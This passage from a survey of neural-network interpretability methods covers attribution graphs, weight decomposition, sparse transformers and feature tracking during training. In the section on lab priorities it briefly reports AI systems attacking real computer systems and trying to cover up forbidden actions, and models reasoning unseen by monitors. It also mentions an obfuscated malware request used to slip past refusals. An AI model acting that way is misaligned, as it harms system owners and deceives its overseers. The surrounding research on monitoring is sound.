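The errors that Ameisen and colleagues add back appear in the graph as nodes with no incoming connections. The method can show that an error contributed to an answer, but not what it represents or where it came from. In one graph for the 18-layer model, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by each node's importance, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt. The second figure is lower because the unexplained input at each step accumulates along the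 path.

These gaps may be largest for unusual inputs. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with strange spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes at the disguised words were errors. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what triggered the refusal. This seriously limits safety work, since attempts to get around a model's training are often unusual on purpose.

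Freezing attention also hides why the model attends to particular words. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by looking for what followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but not why the model attended to the earlier one, which is the whole computation in this case. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

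Inactive features can matter too. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. Any explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan has to include this suppression, but a graph of active features leaves it out. Ameisen and colleagues found it by comparing prompts about known and invented people.

### How a replacement can skip a step

A transcoder that predicts every layer's output perfectly might still compute it differently from the network. Suppose one MLP layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and a later one turns "Texas" into "Austin". A cross-layer transcoder could copy this with one feature for each layer, or it could use a single "Dallas" feature that writes "Texas" into the first layer's output and "Austin" into the later one's. Both versions predict the same outputs as long as the two steps always occur together.

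The penalty on active features favours the single feature, whose penalty under Ameisen and colleagues' formula is 50–71% of that for two features if all the strengths and contributions are equally large. The resulting graph would show Dallas leading directly to Austin, wrongly implying that replacing Texas with California has no effect. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of rewriting in a toy model with a known circuit, and gives preliminary evidence that different transcoders can suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

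This bias leaves steps out of a graph rather than adding false ones, so it is unlikely to explain the two-step route that Lindsey and colleagues found. But this also means that an intermediate step missing from a graph may still have occurred in the model. When Ameisen and colleagues gave each layer its own transcoder, one prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark produced a chain in which features for the city and the country reinforced each other. The chain did not appear in the cross-layer version. The cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths are easier to read, but if the chain exists in the model, they leave out part of the mechanism.

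More systematic tests gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the model and its replacement, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The method therefore seems more useful for choosing which parts to test than for predicting a change's effects many layers later.

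### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for the parts of a computation in a network's weights. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and colleagues published two versions in 2025 and tested them mainly on toy models. (Dan Braun is not the Braun who studied linear networks.) In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a new version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is more than a thousand times smaller than the largest models.

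The method splits each table of weights into rank-one parts that add up to the original table. Each part responds to one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output, as the modes did in the example of the four living things. Unlike the modes, the parts can outnumber the table's rows and columns, and they are chosen so that the network doesn't need them on most inputs.

In the network without a hidden layer, the 28 weights are the sum of four modes, and the prediction for the canary needs three of them. The fourth separates the oak from the rose and contributes nothing to the canary. One could also split the weights into one part per item, each containing the seven weights from that item's input. Each part is also a rank-one table, and each prediction needs only one part. A method that minimises the number of parts in use would therefore select this split over the modes,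 although the modes describe how a network with a hidden layer learns this table.

In a deep network, a second neural network estimates the importance g of every part for every token, from 0 to 1. Training then repeatedly weakens the parts and checks whether the language model's output stays the same:

W′ = m₁P₁ + m₂P₂ + m₃P₃ + ···

The P's are the parts of one weight table, and each m may take any value between that part's importance g and 1. If g is 1, the part has to stay as it is. If g is 0, the output should hardly change, however much of the part remains. Training keeps the importances small, so that each token needs few parts, and also penalizes parts that are needed often. The parts and a remainder add up to the original weights, and training pushes the remainder toward being small and unnecessary.

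The test is meant to cover every combination of unneeded parts, because removing all of them together could hide parts that cancel out. If one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does, so both count as important. Nobody can test all the combinations, so the second of the 2025 versions sampled them at random. The new version also uses gradients to search for the combinations that do the most damage.

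Bushnaq and colleagues started with 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 remained in use. An average token needed 205. How well these parts reproduce the model depends on how much of the rest is removed:

| | loss | training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

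The last column uses the measure that Bushnaq earlier recommended for autoencoders. With only the needed parts, the model performs about as well as it did after 12% of its training. So the 205 parts per token explain a much weaker model than the original.

The search can also still find damaging combinations. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every attack, but they describe their own as "clearly not at all robust" to searches that long.

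When each method was trained in its usual way, the decomposition reproduced the MLP layers better than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when both methods were trained with the same objective, although the decomposition performed better on tests that differed from its training. Most of the parts had clear meanings, but some seemed to do two unrelated things, depending on whether their input was positive or negative.

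The clearest gain over attribution graphs is that attention doesn't have to be frozen, because the same method works on all of a transformer's weight tables. Bushnaq and colleagues found that attention's parts usually span several attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. One pair of parts, for example, detects "it" together with certain forms of "to be". The researchers also traced how the model closes brackets and chooses between "his" and "her", and changed how it predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand. Correctly predicting the effect of such an edit is good evidence for an explanation, because the edit changes the network itself rather than a replacement model.

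### Training a network with few connections

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

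The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the circuits passed both basic tests.

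The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node here is a neuron or a single channel that a layer reads from or writes to. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the text, where the model uses it. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9. A person can follow them all, as with the weights of the small exclusive-or network.

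Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the text so far, so a high average indicates a list inside another list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new mistake from the mechanism is better evidence for it than reproducing answers the researchers already had.

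The same example also shows the limits of the method. The six channels in the explanation have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation leaves out 59 other channels and neurons. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace this circuit without already knowing the task. Interpreting each of the three circuits they studied by hand took them about a day's work.

Sparse models have smaller circuits, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as ordinary models of similar ability. Removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both circuit size and capability. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match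 the most capable models.

Sparse models might still help explain ordinary ones. In preliminary experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activity into that of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated this change into the dense model's activity, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. This suggests that the two models represent the quotation mark in related ways, though not that they use the same circuit.

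Sparsity also makes single weights easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested individual weights in sparse and ordinary models. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had a meaning people could state, far more than in the ordinary models. This restores some of the readability of a network without a hidden layer, where one could look up the weight from "canary" to "can fly". But interpreting a weight between two hidden units still depends on interpreting both units correctly.

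### Why laboratories changed their priorities

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described the goal as something like a highly precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, had also hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda expected less. He thought detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be useful if other safety methods filled the gaps.

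In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made this change official for the DeepMind team, which now measures its progress on proxy tasks that stand in for the safety problems it wants to solve and can be tested. The post recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probes and reading a model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if these fail. It still allows curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a practical task at the end, because such research can easily lose direction.

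Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing models at other levels of detail.

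Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes it more urgent to monitor internal activity directly. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to such behaviour, and they can't wait for a complete account of the model.

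These reasons concern what safety work needs now, not whether full decomposition is possible. A monitor can be useful without explaining how the model computes its answers. The technical results also make the change easier to understand, since the most detailed methods work on small models or simple tasks, and attribution graphs on a large model gave a satisfying account only about a quarter of the time.

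Critics worry that the change will crowd out valuable research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have extra overhead but must compete with methods that treat the model as a black box, so the work that survives may not be the work that produces the most understanding. A reader's comment on DeepMind's post adds that nobody could have predicted the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's theories before they existed. This is a reasonable argument for some open-ended research but weak support for any particular approach, since people remember Newton and Darwin because their theories succeeded.

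Gao and colleagues would like to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in larger, ordinary models. If they find any, researchers would know what to look for in models too large to decompose. A less demanding option is to train a sparse model only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may solve complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, as Lillicrap and Kording suspected.

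The researchers used a detailed explanation to find the failure on long nested lists, which also occurred in ordinary models. This suggests a way to compare the two approaches. A fair test would give one group the circuit and another only the model, then measure how many such faults each group finds in the same amount of time. If the circuit helps enough to justify the effort of finding it, full decomposition would meet the practical standard that DeepMind's team now uses.

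## Can a deep network's learning be followed while it happens?

The methods in the last three sections mostly work on a finished network. To apply them to training, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. The most widely used collection belongs to Pythia, a family of language models built for studying training. Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, all trained on the same data in the same order (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, *LensLapse*, 2026). Training takes 143,000 steps of roughly 2 million tokens each, or about 300 billion tokens in total.

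The input-output function is the easiest to follow because each output keeps the same label throughout training. LensLapse is a web tool that applies the logit lens to successive checkpoints, and at the last layer this gives the model's own prediction. Okada and colleagues gave the 70-million-weight model Pythia-70M the text "The capital of Japan is the city of". "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, lost the top spot for most of the period from step 12,000 to step 56,000, and then regained it. It was the top prediction at only 10 of 38 checkpoints and ended with a probability of 8%. Testing the model only at step 32,000 would have suggested that it had never learned the fact.

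Following representations is harder. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared changes in Pythia's preference for correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book", with changes in the directions that represent words. The preference began to develop by about 100 million training tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. The directions began to approach their final values only after 1 billion tokens and settled after 100 billion. The researchers conclude that models learn word forms before meanings. But a word's direction can keep changing after the model has learned the word's meaning, so the researchers may have dated the learning of meaning too late.

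They could not observe the start of this process in OLMo 3, a newer family, because its developers have not released the earliest checkpoints.

### Why features are hard to match

If a layer's activity rotates during training and the weights of later layers rotate with it, the outputs stay the same, but a probe trained before the rotation stops working. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this the central technical problem of following features. A feature found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at the next, and probes and sparse autoencoders work less well on checkpoints other than the one they were trained on. Training a new autoencoder for each checkpoint doesn't solve the problem, because each one numbers its directions arbitrarily and may divide the activity differently.

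Neurons and attention heads keep their places within one training run. Head 5 in layer 2 is the same component at every checkpoint, but its function can change. The survey cites a case in which heads that first continued repeated text later carried information about a task demonstrated in the prompt. An ability can also persist while the heads responsible for it change.

### Induction heads

The heads that continue repeated text are called induction heads, and they are the best-known example of a circuit that researchers have watched forming. They perform the computation that attribution graphs missed in the "Aunt Sally" example, and they need help from a head in an earlier layer:

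1. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "Sally" now carries the information "preceded by Aunt".
2. When "Aunt" appears again, the induction head looks for a position with this information, finds "Sally", and raises the score for "Sally" as the next token.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic examined many training checkpoints to find out when this circuit forms. They measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss at the 50th token from its loss at the 500th. If the loss is 3.3 at the 50th token and 3.0 at the 500th, the score is −0.3. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this score improved sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

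Induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning could appear together by coincidence or because of a common cause. Removing the heads from the trained model would show that it depends on them, but not that their formation caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues therefore added a "smeared key", which lets attention use the preceding token directly, so a single layer can form an induction head. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models improved sooner.

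This is much stronger evidence than the timing, because the researchers predicted which way the improvement would move and then made it move that way. It isn't conclusive, since easy access to the preceding token could also help other mechanisms. The improvement can also be sudden even when each head changes gradually. The survey cites controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour and their contributions added up to a sharp change.

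### Intervening during training

Angelica Chen and colleagues (2023) studied masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. Some attention heads in these models come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This structure appeared during a sharp drop in the loss, before the models improved on a test of grammar. To test whether the structure caused the improvement, the researchers suppressed it as it emerged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the improvement came later when they did.

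However, interfering with attention may also slow learning in general, so the experiment supports a specific role for the structure only to the extent that grammar is impaired more than other abilities.

Researchers can also start several runs from one checkpoint and change a single factor in each. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues varied only the random noise in gradient descent, then measured the loss along a straight line between the weights of two of the resulting networks. Runs that separated early could end in regions with a barrier of high loss between them, but runs that separated later tended to end in the same region, so the noise no longer affected the outcome much. In other experiments, poor data early in training caused lasting damage, while equally poor data later did not.

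Changing the training data can also reveal which regularities in it produce an ability. The survey describes synthetic tasks in which transformers learned to use examples from the prompt only if items came in bursts and many were rare. Otherwise, they stored the answers in their weights. Such experiments are expensive with large models, but one group trained three models with 6.9 billion weights on differently filtered text and prevented them from acquiring certain knowledge related to biological hazards.

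### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several layers or networks at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. For a token x and a checkpoint c with activity h_c(x), the equations are

f(x) = σ(Σ W_enc(c) h_c(x) + b)

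ĥ_c(x) = W_dec(c) f(x) + b_c

The sum runs over all checkpoints, and σ sets weak values to zero. The list f(x) gives the strength of each feature and is the same for all checkpoints. Each checkpoint has its own decoder W_dec(c), so a feature's direction can differ between checkpoints. Training penalises every active feature in proportion to the length of its direction vector, which pushes this length towards zero at checkpoints where the feature isn't useful.

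The length therefore indicates how strongly a feature is present. If a "volcano" feature has the direction (0.1, 0) at step 1,000 and (0, 0.9) at step 10,000, it has become nine times as strong and turned by 90 degrees, but it is still the same entry in f.

Ge and colleagues found two main groups of features in the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some were present in the random starting network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Almost all the features' directions also turned sharply around then, ending up nearly at right angles to where they had been. Later they turned more slowly, and most features that had formed remained present at over 60% of the checkpoints.

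In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features and features that depend on the wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This was after at least 20 billion tokens of training, much later than the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues observed. The comparison is limited, however, because the models differ and a feature in one middle layer is not an attention head.

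The researchers used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk", to test whether the features mattered. Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features marking the end of phrases like "near the desk". Removing a few tens of the most important features ruined the model's performance, and keeping only those features restored it. The feature that contributed most changed during training, which a graph of accuracy alone would not have shown.

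Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared only two or three checkpoints at a time, in three model families. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the correct answer at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. In Pythia-1B, a feature for words containing "-ists" had shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14 after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for nouns derived from verbs, such as "performance", had 0, 0.18 and 0.82. The researchers interpret this as a shift from word fragments to more general grammatical categories. The shares don't show how large the effects are, so the researchers selected features with large effects before comparing them.

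### What a shared dictionary can hide

Ge and colleagues considered whether a crosscoder might join unrelated features or split one feature into several. They argue that training discourages both, since a wrong match makes reconstruction worse and a needless split wastes space. But they found some splitting among very active features. They also trained linear probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The longer a feature's direction, the smaller the probe's error, with an average correlation of −0.87. Length is therefore a good measure of how readable a feature is. But the crosscoder supplied the labels for these probes, so the test can't show that the network uses these features.

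*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how networks forget earlier tasks, likewise warns against treating crosscoder features as the ground truth.

The shared list f(x) also limits the kinds of change a crosscoder can represent. Each feature has nearly the same pattern of responses at every checkpoint, so the crosscoder would have to represent the neuron's shift from detecting "iy" to detecting "do it yourself" as one feature fading while another grows. This makes the method better suited to tracking when a pattern becomes readable than how one meaning develops into another.

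Because this crosscoder's encoder combines all the checkpoints, a feature's strength at step 1,000 depends partly on activity from step 143,000. The crosscoder is therefore a way to reconstruct the history of a finished run. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which is why Ge and colleagues used only 32.

The alternative is to train a separate dictionary at every checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compared the two approaches on the weight matrix that turns Pythia-160M's final activity into token scores. A dictionary trained on the last checkpoint failed to reconstruct early ones. Separate dictionaries could reconstruct each checkpoint, but they needed far more active features, and their features had no common numbering across checkpoints.

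### Matching separate dictionaries

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate dictionaries and then matched their features by what they respond to. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each of four layers at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They recorded every feature's activity on the same 20,000 tokens and paired features from neighbouring checkpoints one to one to maximise the total correlation. A pair counted as the same feature if its correlation was at least 0.5.

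The researchers were most interested in lasting features, defined as those stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. They found 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 73% of the smaller model's lasting features and 59% of the larger model's were already present.

They removed all of these features at once and compared the damage with that from removing about as many features of two other kinds. Some were "roots", broad features whose activity covers that of many narrower ones, that had not lasted. Others were "leaves", which have no narrower features beneath them. The table gives the increase in loss, with 95% intervals in brackets:

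| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Roots that did not last | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Stecher and colleagues conclude that the lasting features form a scaffold on which much of the model's performance depends. The evidence for this is stronger in the larger model, because the intervals for the first two groups overlap in the smaller one. But in the larger model, removing leaves did more harm than removing the roots that had not lasted, which is hard to reconcile with a simple hierarchy. In the smaller model, almost all the damage came from removing 19 features that were hard to interpret, many of which respond to fragments of characters or encoding errors. Removing the 32 features with clearer meanings increased the loss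 by only 0.001.

The definition of a lasting feature also favours early ones, since a feature that first appears after step 40,000 can't be present at four checkpoints. When Stecher and colleagues required features to be present at all six checkpoints, every feature that qualified had appeared by step 1,000. This follows from the definition, because step 1,000 is one of the six, though they present it as a stronger result.

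The matching itself is the most doubtful part of the study. Two autoencoders can find different features even in the same network, so the next autoencoder may have missed a feature that seems to disappear. Broad features provide more data for a correlation and may be easier to find again. The autoencoders were also trained on at most 256,000 tokens per layer and checkpoint, compared with 800 million for the crosscoders of Ge and colleagues. Repeating the study with other random seeds changed the number of lasting features by at most 12%, but the features themselves may have differed. Matching two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint would show how many features seem to disappear when the network hasn't changed.

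Stecher and colleagues also found that what a lasting feature responds to was mostly settled by step 1,000, but its direction was still almost unrelated to its final direction. Putting the old directions into the finished model increased the loss by 0.96 in the smaller model, slightly more than removing the features did. They take this as evidence that later training calibrates the directions. It could equally mean that the whole layer rotated, which would make an old direction wrong even if the feature had always worked equally well.

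They also observed one change without relying on matching. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39, and the layer's activity became concentrated in far fewer dimensions. The model's loss kept falling steadily throughout, so the change wasn't visible in the loss.

### The local learning coefficient

Some researchers follow a single number, the local learning coefficient, instead of thousands of features, much as Simon and colleagues recommend looking for coarse quantities. The coefficient measures how many ways the weights near a solution can change without raising the loss much. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can compute the same function.

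Start from weights w* at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume shrinks approximately as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that is often 1. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A few small cases show what it measures:

| Loss near the minimum | V shrinks by this factor when ε is divided by 100 | λ |
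|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 100 | 1 |
| ½(1 − ab)² | 10 | ½ |
| a⁴ | about 3.2 | ¼ |

The second row describes the three-unit network from "canary" to "can fly". Doubling a and halving b leaves its output unchanged, so its solutions form a curve, and the loss rises only when the weights leave this curve. The two weights therefore add as much to λ as one ordinary weight would. Researchers call such a solution degenerate, and a lower λ means a more degenerate, or simpler, solution.

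Nobody can calculate this volume for a transformer, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They start at a checkpoint and take many small, noisy steps that favour low loss, while a pull of strength γ keeps the weights close to the start. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

where n is the number of examples and β determines how strongly the sampling avoids high loss. For the loss a², with a negligible pull, the average excess is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is ½, as it should be. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains the difficulty of choosing γ. The sampled region has to be large enough to cover the minimum but small enough to exclude its neighbours.

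The theory connects λ to stages of learning through Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights given the data. With n examples, the most probable region is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.5 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.4 and λ = 40. The first, simpler solution is more probable up to about 2,300 examples. After that, the second solution, which is more complex but more accurate, becomes more probable, and the learner switches to it. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, but according to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), researchers usually treat training like an idealised Bayesian process and then test the resulting predictions on real networks.

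### Stages in a small transformer

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights and two layers of attention. They divided training wherever the curve of estimates briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage:

| Training steps | Change in the model |
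|---|---|
| 0–900 | learns which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts using their position |
| 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads develop, and the model starts to benefit from earlier text |
| After 17,000 | no significant change found |

In the second stage, the attention heads that would later form the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same directions, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of induction.

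In a smaller transformer that learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input, the estimate fell during two late stages. Over the same period, many weights in its final normalisation step went to zero, and the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues think the weights going to zero partly explain why the estimate fell.

Unlike the progress measures for grokking, λ can reveal a change that nobody was looking for, though researchers still have to find out what changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes follow-up work in which George Wang and colleagues estimated λ separately for each attention head. Heads with similar functions had similar λ curves, which led the researchers to a previously unknown circuit for common groups of tokens.

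Hoogland and colleagues discuss several weaknesses of the estimate. The definition applies only at a minimum of the loss, but most checkpoints are not at one. They report stable estimates as long as γ is strong enough, so the result depends partly on that choice. They also had to smooth the curve and set a threshold to decide where it levelled off. Other random starts gave similar stages. But a model changes in so many ways that some change is likely to fall within any given stage, and this overlap doesn't show that degeneracy causes the changes. The word "Drives" in the title is stronger than the paper's own conclusion, which leaves the causal connection to future work.

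### Following a run before it ends

For almost all of these results, researchers first found the mechanism in the finished model, or saw the ability appear, and then looked for earlier signs in saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

Stecher and colleagues tried to use features' activity at step 1,000 to predict which ones would last. Given one feature that would last and one that wouldn't, their method ranked the pair correctly about four times out of five. It would be less useful in practice than that suggests, because lasting features are rare. Only four of the 37 features it ranked highest in the smaller model lasted, though chance would have given fewer than one.

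Comparing repeated training runs is more practical. The survey cites evidence that abilities usually appear at similar stages when models start from different random weights, although some runs differ considerably. Researchers could therefore analyse one run in detail and watch for the same internal signs in the next. They can also fine-tune smaller models, measure how much sooner an ability appears as a result, and use this to predict whether it will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. This method predicts what a model will be able to do but doesn't reveal how the model does it.

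### How far the theory of shallow networks applies

In a linear network with one hidden layer, the singular values of the data predict which modes the network learns first and when. Large language models also learn in a consistent order, and measurements support part of this claim. Ge and colleagues found that early in training, Pythia's predictions closely matched the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and its loss came close to the lowest value possible with those frequencies alone. Other researchers followed a million tokens through five training runs and found that models learn frequent tokens earlier.

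These results support the general prediction that strong regularities are learned first, but they don't test the formula, because a token's frequency is not a singular value and none of the studies calculated when a pattern should appear. The evidence that complex features come later is even weaker. Ge and colleagues asked a language model to rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings correlated at 0.31 with the time at which each feature was strongest. Complexity therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing, and a complex feature is not necessarily a weak regularity in the data.

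The comparison between stages is mostly an analogy. In the linear theory, the loss levels off because the network is near a saddle point. Hoogland and colleagues defined their stages by plateaus in λ, and nobody has shown that these correspond to saddle points. The survey describes the link between saddle points and attention-head specialisation in realistic transformers as unsettled. Smooth loss curves don't rule out such a link, because Martin and colleagues also found them in large linear networks.

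The measurements disagree with the theory in two respects. First, once a linear network's weights have aligned with the data, each mode keeps its direction in the hidden layer and only its strength changes. In Pythia, the directions turned sharply around step 1,000, when the loss had already fallen a long way, and kept turning afterwards. Second, linear networks that start from small weights learn increasingly complex approximations of the data, but Hoogland and colleagues found that the transformers they studied became simpler during some stages. They say current theories of development do not account for this.

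The earliest stage would be the best place for a direct test. A table of how often each token follows every other has the same form as the table of four living things, with the current token as the item and the next token as the property. Researchers could calculate the table's modes before training and check whether a small language model learns them in the predicted order and at the predicted times. They would first have to adapt the formula, because tokens differ widely in frequency and language models do not minimise squared error.
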